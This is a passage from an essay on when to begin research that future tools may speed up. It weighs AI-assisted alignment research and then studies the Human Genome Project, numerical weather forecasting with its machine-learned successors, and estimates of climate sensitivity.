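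Byrnes also rejects hurrying towards the endgame so that the most useful work can begin. That would be like having every safety researcher hibernate for several years. One commenter offered a possible reason to hurry. If AI systems do most of the research just before AGI, the outcome may depend on the share of them that work on safety. With three leading developers, one of which is devoted to safety, that share might be a third. If five more developers caught up within two years, it might fall to an eighth. This argument would justify hurrying only if AI systems could already do good safety research and the larger share made up for the human research lost.

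### Work that AI researchers could take over

By Ord's calculation, early work is almost worthless if a great deal of AI research follows it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, values it more highly because AI systems can be pointed towards research that people have already begun and partly understand. Otherwise, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. It could therefore make sense to start work that would take humans decades, even if AI systems take over most research within a few years. Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents pursue goals and make decisions.

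The experiments on AI agents give this some support, but only for certain kinds of work. Human ideas gave Chen and colleagues' agents no advantage in raising a score, but they were crucial in designing new benchmarks, a task whose results could not be scored. Agent foundations looks more like the benchmark work because it has no obvious score either.

Several commenters disagreed with Nesov. One guessed that the early arrival of powerful AI would still make long-term research about ten times less useful, since researchers could spend the time on existing systems instead. The same commenter warned that a flawed theory might mislead AI researchers. Others argued about who would choose the topics. If the heads of AI laboratories decide what their agents study, they may ignore unpopular ideas, so a researcher should spend time now earning credibility. If outsiders can still use nearly the best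 models, learning how to direct them may be more useful. But the laboratories have most of the computing power and may stop selling access to their strongest models.

Part of this disagreement is about how human and AI work combine. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025) describes two models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain amount of research, and it does not matter who does it. If people do 10 units and AI systems do 990, 10% more human work raises the total by only 0.1%. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the work of AI systems, so their understanding limits how much useful research the systems produce. Then 10% more human understanding gives 10% more research, however many AI systems there are.

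Ord's discount depends on the additive model. In that model, with logarithmic returns, a topic's value is proportional to ln(x + A), where x is the early human work and A is the later AI work. An extra unit of early work adds 1/(x + A), which is tiny if A is a hundred times x. In the multiplicative model, AI multiplies the results of human understanding by a factor M. The value is then proportional to ln(x·M) = ln x + ln M, so an extra unit of early work adds 1/x whatever M is. Early work therefore keeps its full value even if AI help is certain.

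The multiplicative model applies only while human supervision is the main limit. Replying to Gietelink Oldenziel, one commenter doubted that this would last long and preferred to work on ways of supervising more capable AI systems, which would help with every research problem at once. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can yet measure scientifically how likely a given system is to cause a catastrophe, so it is hard to know whether better supervision has made it safe to use. Another commenter found language models useful only for questions the commenter could almost answer alone, because only then were wrong answers recognisable. That fits the multiplicative model, but it is one person's experience with 2025 language models.

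Someone who is unsure which model is right can combine them. If r is the probability that human understanding will still be the main limit when AI help arrives, early work keeps about 1 − p + p·r of its value. With a 90% chance of help (p = 0.9), that is 10% if r is zero and 37% if r is 30%. The higher figure applies only to work that leaves people better able to direct and judge later research. Routine programming does little to build those abilities, and one of Nesov's commenters suggested delaying projects that are mostly engineering until AI has advanced enough that engineering takes little effort.

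## The Human Genome Project

When the 1988 National Research Council committee drew up its plan, a skilled laboratory worker could produce 50,000 to 100,000 bases of finished sequence a year, at $1 to $2 a base. (A base is one nucleotide, and a finished sequence has been pieced together and checked.) At the faster rate and lower price, the three billion bases of human DNA would have taken 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. The committee also wanted the genomes of several other species, which biologists would need to interpret the human one, and this doubled the estimate to $6 billion.

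### Maps first, sequencing later

The committee proposed spending $200 million a year, about 3% of what the US government spent on biological research, for 15 years. Much of the early money would go to better methods. The committee had considered building one or a few large centres and starting immediately with existing methods, but thought this too slow and too expensive. It also decided against relying on ordinary research grants, since the sequence would then take more than 20 years, if it ever appeared.

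Mapping would start immediately. Genetic linkage mapping, the most advanced kind, works out the order of landmarks along a chromosome from how often family members inherit them together. The committee expected a detailed linkage map to take several years and cost about $40 million. Other groups would sequence smaller genomes, such as those of bacteria, yeast and a nematode, which would help biologists recognise the matching human genes. The grants for five- to tenfold improvements would go to competing groups. The committee opposed large sequencing centres for the time being, partly because small groups had made nearly all the major advances in method, and partly because competition would show which groups deserved more money.

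These stages overlapped because the committee thought that many practical problems appear only once people try the work. Some groups would improve the machines while others tried to read a million bases in a row, five to ten times the record. The committee also warned that speeding up one step would rarely speed up the whole job by as much. Preparing the DNA took more time than reading it, and nobody had yet automated the preparation.

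### An old method, much improved

The project read human DNA with a method that Fred Sanger's group in Cambridge, England, had published in 1977. An enzyme copies a strand of DNA from a fixed starting point, using the four bases A, C, G and T. The chemist adds a little of a modified A, which stops the copying wherever the enzyme uses it. Different copies stop at different places, so the result is a mixture of fragments that each end at an A. Three more reactions do the same for C, G and T. An electric field then pulls the fragments through a gel. Shorter fragments move faster, so even those that differ in length by a single base separate. If the shortest fragment ends in G, the next in A and the next in T, the sequence begins GAT.

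In 1988 technicians usually made the fragments radioactive, ran the four reactions side by side in a flat slab of gel, and read the pattern off an X-ray film by eye. Each reading covered only 250 to 500 bases, so reading the whole genome three times would have taken roughly 18 to 36 million readings. Fluorescent dyes removed the need for film, because a laser could detect the dyed fragments as they passed. With a different colour for each base, all four reactions could share one lane of the gel. Capillary machines then replaced the slab with thin tubes, so technicians no longer had to pour and load gels by hand.

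*The Human Genome Project* (2003), by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who helped to lead the project, reports that the capillary machines worked badly in large-scale use for their first few months in 1999. By January 2000, however, the project's 20 centres were together sequencing 1,000 bases a second. In the mid-1980s, even the best-equipped laboratory needed a day to sequence that many. The average centre was producing over 4,000 times as much as such a laboratory, although it was a much larger operation.

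The committee had also hoped for entirely different methods, and suggested mass spectrometry, magnetic resonance and electron microscopy. It noted that hardly anyone was working on such ideas. Schloss's *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* describes several new methods that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported during the project, including mass spectrometry, scanning DNA with a very fine probe, and nanopore sequencing, which passes a strand of DNA through a tiny hole.

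None of these methods was ready for large-scale work when the project ended in 2003. According to *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020), automated Sanger sequencing still dominated and the alternatives were at an early stage. The inventors of nanopore sequencing had the idea in 1989, won an NIH grant in 1995 and demonstrated the principle in 1996, but the first commercial machine did not appear until 2015. A 1991 grant for the probe method led, through research on how DNA stretches, to a mapping device that reached the market in 2013. The project would have finished years late if it had relied on a radically new method. It needed a far better version of technology that sequencing laboratories already had in 1988.

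### Targets, results and the starting price

In 1998 the project's planners set a goal of sequencing 500 million finished bases a year for under 25 cents per base. By November 2002 the centres could sequence more than 1,400 million a year for under 9 cents per base. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives the same figures and adds that in 1998 the project needed only a two- to threefold improvement to meet its sequencing goals.

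Sources disagree about how far the price fell over the whole project. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, describe the final price of 9 cents a base as a reduction of at least 100,000-fold, which would require a starting price of about $9,000. The price fell only 11- to 22-fold from the $1 to $2 that the committee reported in 1988. It did eventually fall more than 100,000-fold, but mostly after the project ended.

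Sequencing was also a fairly small part of the project's cost. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, estimate that the working draft cost about $300 million worldwide and finishing it another $150 million, or about 16 cents a base in total. The usual estimate for the whole project is $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, which also covers maps, new technology and the genomes of other species. The two totals are not strictly comparable, but sequencing human DNA seems to have taken about a sixth of the money.

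### Maps that went out of date

Better tools can also make preparatory work obsolete. The first complete linkage map of the human genome, published in 1987, had 403 markers, which researchers found by cutting DNA with enzymes and comparing the lengths of the pieces. This method was slow, and by 1991 some people doubted that the project would reach its goal of markers about one centimorgan apart. (Two markers one centimorgan apart become separated in about 1% of inheritances.) The NIH therefore started an "index map" with markers 10 to 15 centimorgans apart for geneticists to use in the meantime.

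Microsatellites, short stretches of repeated DNA whose length varies from person to person, soon overtook it. Any laboratory could test for them with a standard copying technique, so groups could easily share their markers. In 1994 the French laboratory Généthon published a map of 2,066 microsatellites covering the whole genome. Together with other groups, it then produced a map of more than 5,800 markers, on average 0.7 centimorgans apart. The NIH cut its spending on linkage maps and encouraged the researchers to move to physical maps, which record positions along the DNA itself. It could redirect money quickly because its genome grants normally lasted three years, while most NIH institutes gave five-year grants.

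Physical maps were harder to make. Researchers copied pieces of human DNA inside bacteria or yeast and worked out how the pieces overlapped. Yeast could hold the longest pieces, but it often lost parts of them or joined pieces from different places. When sequencing began, mapping could not keep up, and the centres repeatedly ran short of mapped DNA, which held up sequencing for a time.

### Celera and the new schedule

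In 1994 John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were leading the sequencing of the nematode worm, proposed starting on human DNA two or three years before the NIH had expected to pay for it. The NIH compromised by funding pilot projects. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) dates the announcement of the grants to January 1996. After two years the pilot projects had finished 22.8 million bases, less than 1% of the genome.

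In May 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, entered the field. It planned to sequence the whole genome by 2001 and sell access to the data. The public project mapped large pieces of DNA and sequenced them one at a time. Celera intended to break up the entire genome at random, sequence the fragments and have computers fit them together, a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing.

The public centres spent that summer comparing the two approaches on regions of their choice. In October 1998 they announced that they would produce a working draft by 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003, two years earlier than planned. In February 1999, with less than 15% of the genome sequenced, they brought the draft forward by another 18 months. They now had to raise output about tenfold within a few months, although attempts to raise it more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. The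 plan also depended on the new capillary machines, which were then performing badly. The public project and Celera announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project completed its finished sequence in April 2003.

Competition from Celera was probably the main reason the project accelerated when it did, but faster sequencing was already possible. Collins and colleagues write that leaders of the large centres had been asking for a dramatic acceleration since the mid-1990s, and that the necessary advances in automation, software and instruments were in place by early 1999. Competition also led the project to deliver a draft first. Biologists who tested draft-quality data found it fairly useful, but less useful than the finished sequence the project had promised.

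### What a later start would have saved

The price of sequencing fell so far after 2003 that the project can look as if it started too early. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, gives the cost of sequencing a human genome at NIH-funded centres. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the matching cost of raw sequence, which is the machines' output before assembly.

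| Date | Cost per million raw bases | Calculated cost per genome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $397 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $3.81 | $343,000 |
| October 2011 | $0.09 | $7,743 |
| January 2015 | $0.04 | $3,970 |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | $525 |

For most of this period, the cost per genome was a calculation, not a price that anyone paid. The NIH multiplied the cost of raw sequence, from whatever species the centres were working on, by the amount that a human genome would need. For 2001 it assumed that machines would read each of the three billion bases six times, or 18 billion raw bases in total. In 2008 it switched to new machines that sequenced huge numbers of fragments in parallel. Their readings were much shorter, so it soon raised the assumption to 30 times. Because of this change, the calculated cost of a genome fell only 21-fold in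 the year to October 2008, while the cost of raw sequence fell 104-fold.

Between September 2001 and October 2007, the cost of sequencing a human genome halved about every 19 or 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. A planner who extended that trend would have expected a $1,000 genome in about 2028, but the calculated cost came within 2% of $1,000 in February 2017.

If the public project had waited until October 2008 to sequence the human genome, it would have saved at most the $450 million spent on the draft and the finishing, minus the cost of doing the work in 2008. It might also have saved some of the cost of mapping, since shotgun methods that needed no map were gaining ground by 2002. But it could not have produced the first human genome for $343,000. That figure is for resequencing, in which a computer places short reads from a new person by comparing them with an existing reference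 genome. It also excludes assembly, most of the analysis and closing gaps. Without a reference, the project would have had to assemble the genome from the fragments alone, which is much harder when the fragments are short.

The dog genome is a better guide to the cost of a first sequence. It is about as large as the human genome, and scientists published it in 2005 after spending about $30 million, a tenth of the cost of the human draft. The NIH's calculated cost for October 2005 was $13.8 million, less than half of what the dog project spent. The comparison suggests that waiting a few years could have saved most of the sequencing bill, provided that someone else had built the centres and trained their staff. The dog project inherited much of this from the human one.

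Public money also contributed to the machines of 2008. In 2004 the NIH began a programme to make sequencing 100 times cheaper in five years and another 100 times cheaper in the next five. The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* put the cost of a mammalian genome then at $10 million to $50 million. The calculated cost fell below $100,000 in October 2009, roughly on schedule, but missed the $1,000 target by about three years. Schloss, who directed the NIH's technology programme, writes that it helped fund versions of virtually all of today's commercial sequencing technologies. In *The future of sequencing* (2014), Greenleaf and Sidow, two Stanford researchers with less of a stake, also credit NIH investments with seeding much of the progress.

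The machines might have appeared without the project. Companies had their own reasons to build them, and some later NIH grants could have gone ahead anyway. But machines that read DNA in short pieces are most useful when a reference genome exists, so without one they would probably have had fewer buyers. Waiting for the machines might therefore have slowed their development, an effect that the formula for the best wait ignores.

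The project postponed the expensive part, doing more than 85% of the sequencing after February 1999, in the last four of its 13 years. Waiting until 2008 would have delayed every study that used the sequence by about five more years. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand regard the first assemblies as a prerequisite for all the later large-scale work they describe, including comparisons between species and studies of human variation.

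### HapMap and the cost of 250 genomes

The International HapMap Project faced a similar choice in 2002. It aimed to catalogue the common differences between people's genomes, those with a frequency of at least 5%, so that researchers could look for links with disease. It needed DNA from more than 250 people, and fully sequencing their genomes might have cost $2.5 billion or more, nearly as much as the entire Human Genome Project.

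HapMap's researchers reduced the amount of sequencing they needed instead of waiting for the price to fall. They sequenced selected parts of the genome at somewhat lower quality to find places where people differ. They then tested more people at those places only, which is much cheaper than reading everything in between. The results, published in 2005, showed that people inherit neighbouring differences together in blocks, so one difference can indicate which others are likely to be nearby. Manufacturers used this information and data from a later project to make chips that now test nearly two million positions for about $50 a person. Studies based on such chips have linked more than 70,000 differences to human traits and diseases.

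At the October 2008 price, 250 genomes would have cost about $86 million, and two years later about $7 million. Waiting would have given researchers far more complete data, including rare differences that HapMap was not designed to catalogue, but they would have lost several years of disease studies. The workaround still depended on earlier spending, because it needed both the reference genome and the previous fall in prices.

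### The critics of 1988–1990

*The Human Genome Project* (Cook-Deegan, 1991) said that the project's future was still in doubt and that opposition, intense from the beginning, showed little sign of easing. The 1988 committee and the project's later managers both listed objections, but because they supported the project, they may have preferred objections they could answer.

The project finished in 13 years instead of 15 and cost slightly less than the planned $3 billion, although some scientists had doubted that it could keep to its schedule or budget. They had good reason for doubt, since the first estimate, from the mid-1980s, was about $100 million, a thirtieth of the figure that the committee reached a few years later. Critics also predicted that such repetitive work would put off the best scientists. Collins and colleagues, who are not neutral, report that the scale of the problem attracted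 top scientists.

Another objection was that at most 5% of the genome was thought to code for proteins, so biologists should sequence only copies of active genes. The committee agreed that this made sense with 1988 methods, but predicted that once sequencing became cheap, picking out the genes first would take more effort than sequencing everything. The project eventually did both, collecting 15,000 full-length gene copies alongside the complete sequence. HapMap could not have worked with gene copies alone, because it needed landmarks throughout the genome.

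The critics were closer to the truth in arguing that biologists would not be able to use so much information. The committee itself accepted that the function of most genes would remain unknown for decades after the sequence was complete. Explaining how genes affect health was the main reason for the project, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand write that progress towards this mostly began years later. Researchers have since found many thousands of connections between genes and health, but still understand most of them poorly.

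Critics also feared that the project would take money from other biology. The committee asked for additional funds, and Congress gave genome research its own budget lines starting in fiscal year 1988. Nobody knows whether Congress would otherwise have spent that money on other biological research.

### The five questions

1. **Was the tool's improvement measurable?** Yes, as a price per base, but less reliably than the long cost series suggests. In the mid-1990s the centres counted completed sequence in many different ways, and the NIH had to design a standard progress report. It collected the first formal reports behind the cost series in October 2001, when the project was already 11 years old.

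2. **Was there a physical or economic reason to expect it?** There was, and the committee could point to prototypes. Groups at the California Institute of Technology, the chemical company DuPont and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory were working towards a commercial machine that would read 15,000 bases a day. A Japanese consortium was aiming for a million a day at about 20 cents each, not counting the cost of preparing the DNA. The biology laboratories that already sequenced genes by hand were obvious customers.

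3. **What did the programme do in the meantime?** It made maps that geneticists used straight away to find disease genes. It also sequenced bacteria, yeast and the nematode worm, which gave the centres practice on smaller genomes and produced results that were useful even without a human sequence.

4. **Could anyone check the tool's output?** Yes, because another laboratory can sequence the same DNA again. Two centres rechecked randomly chosen files from each of the others. The final standard allowed one error in 10,000 bases, ten times stricter than the committee's limit.

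5. **What did it cost if the tool was late?** Less than the committee's caution might suggest. At $1 a base, its budget of $200 million a year for 15 years would have just paid for the human sequence with 1988 methods, leaving nothing for maps or other species. At $2 a base, it would have paid for half. About 2,000 skilled people would have had to spend 15 years on the work, and it is doubtful that the project could have recruited them.

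## Weather and climate models

The genome project needed better versions of machines that already existed. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, had no such machine when he published *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* in 1922. His book explained how to calculate the coming weather from the laws of physics, but until 1950 no computer could do the calculations as fast as the weather changed. Since then, faster computers have helped improve forecasts decade after decade, but for about forty years they did much less to settle how much the planet warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

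### How a numerical forecast works

A numerical forecast treats the atmosphere as a grid of cells. Each cell has one value for pressure, temperature, density and humidity, and three for the wind, which can blow east–west, north–south and up or down. The Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes listed these seven quantities in 1904 and found seven equations to link them. The equations describe how forces accelerate the air, how mass moves from cell to cell without appearing or disappearing, and how heat changes temperature and pressure. From the values in a cell and its neighbours, a computer works out how fast each quantity is changing. It then steps forward in time:

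new value = old value + rate of change × length of the step.

After updating every cell, the computer repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the date being forecast. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes a European model with two million columns of cells. It took 1,440 steps to forecast ten days, with each step advancing the simulated weather by ten minutes.

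Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a grid cell, so the equations cannot represent them directly. Modellers use approximate rules to estimate their average effect on the cell. The model also needs a starting value for every cell, including those where nobody has measured anything. Forecasters combine the latest observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier, and call the result an analysis. Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so forecasters also run the model about 50 times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results diverge.

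### Richardson's forecast of 1922

Richardson calculated his forecast by hand for two places in central Europe. One person could not calculate as fast as the weather changed, so he forecast the weather for a day long past, starting from observations made at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910. He did much of the work during the First World War and, according to American Scientist, described his office as "a heap of hay in a cold rest billet".

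Richardson's 23 pages of calculations predicted that surface air pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa, and a rise of 145 hPa would exceed the usual difference between a severe storm and settled fine weather. The actual pressure had hardly changed.

Richardson published his failed forecast anyway, along with a description of how the method might one day work. He imagined 64,000 human computers in a huge round theatre with a map of the world painted on its walls. Each group would calculate the weather for its own part of the map, while someone in the middle shone a coloured light on groups that got ahead or fell behind. Even 64,000 people were probably too few, since Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite an estimate of 204,800 for the earliest numerical models.

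### What was missing besides speed

The theatre full of human computers that Richardson imagined would have produced the same wrong forecast sooner. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) describes a computer model that uses Richardson's method, grid and data. It gives a pressure rise of 145.4 hPa, compared with Richardson's 145.1, so his arithmetic was almost perfect. After Lynch adjusted the starting data to balance the winds and pressures, the model gave a fall of 0.9 hPa, close to what happened.

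Balance matters because surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, which changes when more air flows into a column than out of it. The difference between inflow and outflow is tiny compared with the winds. Suppose errors in the winds on opposite sides of a cell 200 km wide create a false net inflow of one metre per second at every height. The calculation then adds 1/200,000 of the column's air every second, which raises a pressure of 1,000 hPa by 108 hPa over six hours. No observer in 1910 could measure winds well enough to prevent such an error. Lynch (2004) points out in *Richardson's Forecast* that the Austrian meteorologist Max Margules had shown as early as 1904 that this way of predicting pressure was bound to fail.

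Richardson traced the error to his starting winds and suggested smoothing the data, so he was close to a solution. But Lynch's particular remedy would have been difficult by hand, because it filters fast oscillations out of a series of short model runs.

Even with balanced data, Richardson would have failed if he had carried on for a whole day. In 1928 the mathematicians Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy found that the grid spacing limits how long a time step this kind of calculation can safely take. In the simplest case, the step must be shorter than the time the fastest wave needs to cross one cell. Otherwise errors multiply until they swamp the result. The fastest waves relevant here are gravity waves, in which air bobs up and down, and they can travel at about 300 metres per second. They cross a 200 km cell in 11 minutes, so a six-hour forecast needs more than 30 steps, whereas Richardson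 used one.

The limit also increases the computation needed for finer detail. If modellers halve the width of the cells, they need four times as many columns and twice as many time steps, which means eight times as much computation.

Two more things had to change. Forecasters had few measurements from high in the atmosphere until they began to launch networks of radiosondes, balloons that carry instruments and radio back the readings. And someone had to find equations that a slow computer could manage. The American meteorologist Jule Charney did so in the late 1940s by removing gravity waves from the equations altogether, since they have little effect on the weather. In the simplest version, air at one level keeps its total spin as it moves:

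d(ζ + f)/dt = 0,

where ζ is the air's spin relative to the ground and f is the spin it has because the Earth rotates. If air moves north in the northern hemisphere, f increases and ζ must decrease by the same amount, which makes the flow curve. This equation does not use the small difference between inflow and outflow that had ruined Richardson's forecast. It also permits much longer steps, because the fastest thing left in it is roughly the wind. With cells 700 km wide, gravity waves would limit the step to about 39 minutes, whereas a wind of 50 metres per second allows nearly four hours.

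### The ENIAC forecasts of 1950

Charney's equations were designed for a computer that did not exist yet. The mathematician John von Neumann began building one in 1946 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and the US Navy funded a weather project to go with it. His team first planned to solve the full equations, but these required such short time steps that the computation might have been too much even for the new machine. Charney's group had its method ready by early 1950, but the engineers still had two years of work to do, so the group borrowed ENIAC, an electronic computer in Aberdeen, Maryland.

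History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather* describes a grid of 270 points about 700 km apart, covering North America, with three-hour time steps. Other accounts give about 300 points and one-hour steps. Charney's group made four 24-hour forecasts for days that had already passed. Each took about 24 hours to compute, most of it spent handling some 25,000 punched cards.

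The forecasts did reasonably well at reproducing the broad pattern of winds at the height with about half the atmosphere's mass below it, but they did not predict rain or temperature. Charney later recalled that the group was surprised by how good they were, since hardly anyone had expected such a simple equation to predict real weather. In 1954, a team in Stockholm made the first such forecasts to be ready before the weather they predicted.

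More elaborate models were not immediately better. The Princeton group added a second and third level to its model and reproduced a severe storm from November 1950, but its success turned out to be largely luck. The models with several levels did consistently worse than the single-level one, so US forecasters used the single-level model when they began regular operations in 1958. In 1966 the German and US weather services went back to the full equations that Richardson had tried to solve. By then they had computers that could take short time steps and methods for balancing the starting data, and the US forecasts improved at once.

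### How much forecasts have improved, and why

US forecasters have scored their 36-hour forecasts the same way since 1955, which Lynch calls the longest such record. The 72-hour forecast took about 15 years to become as good as the 36-hour forecast had been, which matches the usual rule that forecasts gain a day per decade. Bauer and colleagues found the same rate for forecasts three to ten days ahead, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

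In Thompson and colleagues' data from the US weather agency NOAA, the average error in temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and each tenfold increase was associated with a drop in error of about a third of a degree. If that relationship held, halving the remaining error would take roughly 35,000 times as much computing power. Forecasts could improve steadily only because computers improved exponentially, as Moore's law described.

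Differences in computing power account statistically for 94% of the variation in the three-day error and 73% in the seven-day error. These percentages overstate computing's contribution because satellites, methods and knowledge improved over the same decades, and the statistical fit does not separate their effects from those of computing. Thompson and colleagues have a better argument that computing power caused improvements. NOAA can let a calculation that has to finish in one hour run for two and see whether the forecast gets better. The agency then uses the result to justify a faster computer. This is a cheap way to test a bet on a future tool, because a slow computer with extra time can stand in for a fast one, but it works only where the tool's main advantage is speed.

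Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to separate the causes of improvement in forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They compared the Centre's actual forecasts over three decades with those of a single fixed model, which could improve only through better observations. Better models contributed most, better starting conditions contributed a great deal around 2000, and additional observations contributed less. The comparison covers only the satellite era and the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics, so it does not measure how much the first radiosondes or satellites improved forecasts. In a later evaluation, ECMWF put the fixed model's gain since 2001 at about 1.5% a decade.

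These findings conflict less with Thompson and colleagues' than they seem to, because a better model often has smaller cells, which need a faster computer. The European Centre's cells shrank from 210 km across in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Bauer and colleagues think the contributions are hard to separate, because an accurate model makes observations more useful, and those observations improve the next forecast.

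Forecasters have received large amounts of satellite data since the 1980s, but at first they lacked a good way to use it. In 1997, after more than ten years of development, the European Centre introduced a method that fits the model to observations spread over several hours rather than to a single moment. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean, had for years been much worse than those for the northern, but the gap almost closed after 1999.

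Gaps in the observations can still spoil a forecast thousands of kilometres away. In February 2014 a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong, and researchers traced the likely source to the tropical eastern Pacific, where few instruments measure the wind. A faster computer would not have supplied the missing measurements. When the researchers reran the forecast with conditions in that region kept close to what actually happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

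### Machine-learned forecasts

Since February 2025 the European Centre has also run the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which was trained on past weather and does not solve the equations of motion. During training it receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state six hours later, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. To forecast ten days, it feeds its own predictions back in 40 times. The 1928 limit on step length does not apply to it, which is one reason it takes so little energy to run. ECMWF (2025) puts the energy saving at about 1,000-fold per forecast, excluding the energy used to produce the training data.

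The learned model is already more accurate in most respects. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of the centre's physical model. For rain and snow, it gives half a day to a day of extra warning. At the usual rate of a day per decade, that would be five to ten years of progress, although that rate describes broad pressure patterns rather than rain. The physical model was also improving, and by one important measure its November 2024 upgrade was its best since 2011.

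AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physical model does, but it tends to predict storms that are too weak. It also underestimates some other extremes. When up to 446 mm of rain fell in 24 hours in the southern Alps in April 2025, both models predicted too little, and AIFS seemed to underestimate the rain more. One likely reason is that its grid cells are about 30 km across, compared with 9 km in the physical model. But when France had a heatwave two weeks later, AIFS predicted the temperatures more accurately than the physical model did.

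AIFS depends on the physical models it outperforms. According to Lang and Magnusson in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the version that produces many forecasts at once was trained on 38 years of ERA5 data and eight years of the centre's daily analyses. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a complete and consistent history of the atmosphere that the centre produced by feeding decades of old observations through one modern physical model. AIFS also needs a fresh analysis from the physical system for each forecast.

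The dependence became obvious when the centre updated its physical system and the soil-moisture values in the analysis changed. AIFS began to predict patches of rain far from any real weather system. It had learned the real correlation between wet soil and rain, but it predicted rain as if the soil caused it. ECMWF (2026) calls the episode "Rain Pox". The centre corrected the soil data and retrained the model to rely less on them.

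A larger update in May 2026 changed how the physical model represents sea ice and the ocean. This time the developers knew in advance that the update would harm AIFS, so they retrained AIFS on five months of data from the new system. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that errors in Arctic temperature still grew by up to 30% when they compared each version with its own analysis. Judged against thermometer readings, the new AIFS was still generally better in the Arctic than the physical model. ECMWF plans to develop the two systems together, and thinks it highly probable that each major update of the physical model will require a new AIFS (ECMWF, 2026).

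The learned models are now moving into longer forecasts. In December 2026 the centre announced that it had started experimental real-time runs of a version that forecasts six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that this version matches the physical model's skill from the second week to the sixth, with markedly smaller systematic errors. Its developers kept the years 2007 to 2011 out of the training data to test it on them.

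Another prototype could reduce the dependence on physical models. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that learns from instrument readings alone, without ERA5 or a daily analysis, and has begun to run in real time. The system uses only some of the available observations so far. The centre is still investing in the old approach. In August 2026 it announced that it had started to produce ERA5's successor, which will cover more than 75 years. It expects the first part towards the end of 2027, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

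Researchers built the ERA5 archive to study the climate, but it also provided the data that machine-learned forecasters needed, although it was not planned for that use. The archive may be the part of this history most relevant to preparing for future tools, because a careful record of the past atmosphere was useful whatever tool came next.

### A question that faster computers did not settle

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide once the climate had time to adjust. Scientists have no direct observations of a recent doubling and the full adjustment to it. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Jule Charney estimated the sensitivity in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, relying mainly on a handful of models from two research groups. The panel gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most likely value.

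The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, then returned to the original range in 2013. According to figures from Bauer and colleagues, computing power at weather centres grew about tenfold every five years, which amounts to a several-million-fold increase between 1979 and 2013.

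The main difficulty is feedback. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and warming also changes ice and clouds. If these responses add back a fraction f of the warming, the total is

1.2 / (1 − f) °C.

A feedback factor f of 0.6 gives 3°C of warming, while 0.5 gives 2.4°C and 0.7 gives 4°C. A modest uncertainty about feedback therefore produces a large uncertainty about warming, especially at the upper end.

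Clouds are the most uncertain part of climate models. Many of the low clouds that reflect sunlight are only a few hundred metres across, far smaller than a model's cells, so each modelling group has to choose rules to represent them. Faster computers let the groups include more processes and finer detail, but the groups still could not tell whose rules were right. In the models available to the IPCC for its 2021 report, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6°C, a wider spread than in the previous generation. Cells 1 km across would represent large storm clouds directly, but some smaller clouds would still need approximate rules, and Bauer and colleagues thought it unclear whether cells of that size would remove the uncertainties.

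The range finally narrowed when researchers combined different kinds of evidence. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Sherwood, Webb and colleagues used studies of individual feedbacks, the warming observed since the nineteenth century, and traces of ancient climates. They found a sensitivity below 2°C hard to reconcile with any of the three. The amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against anything above 4.5°C. From all the evidence together, they estimated a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the 1979 range.

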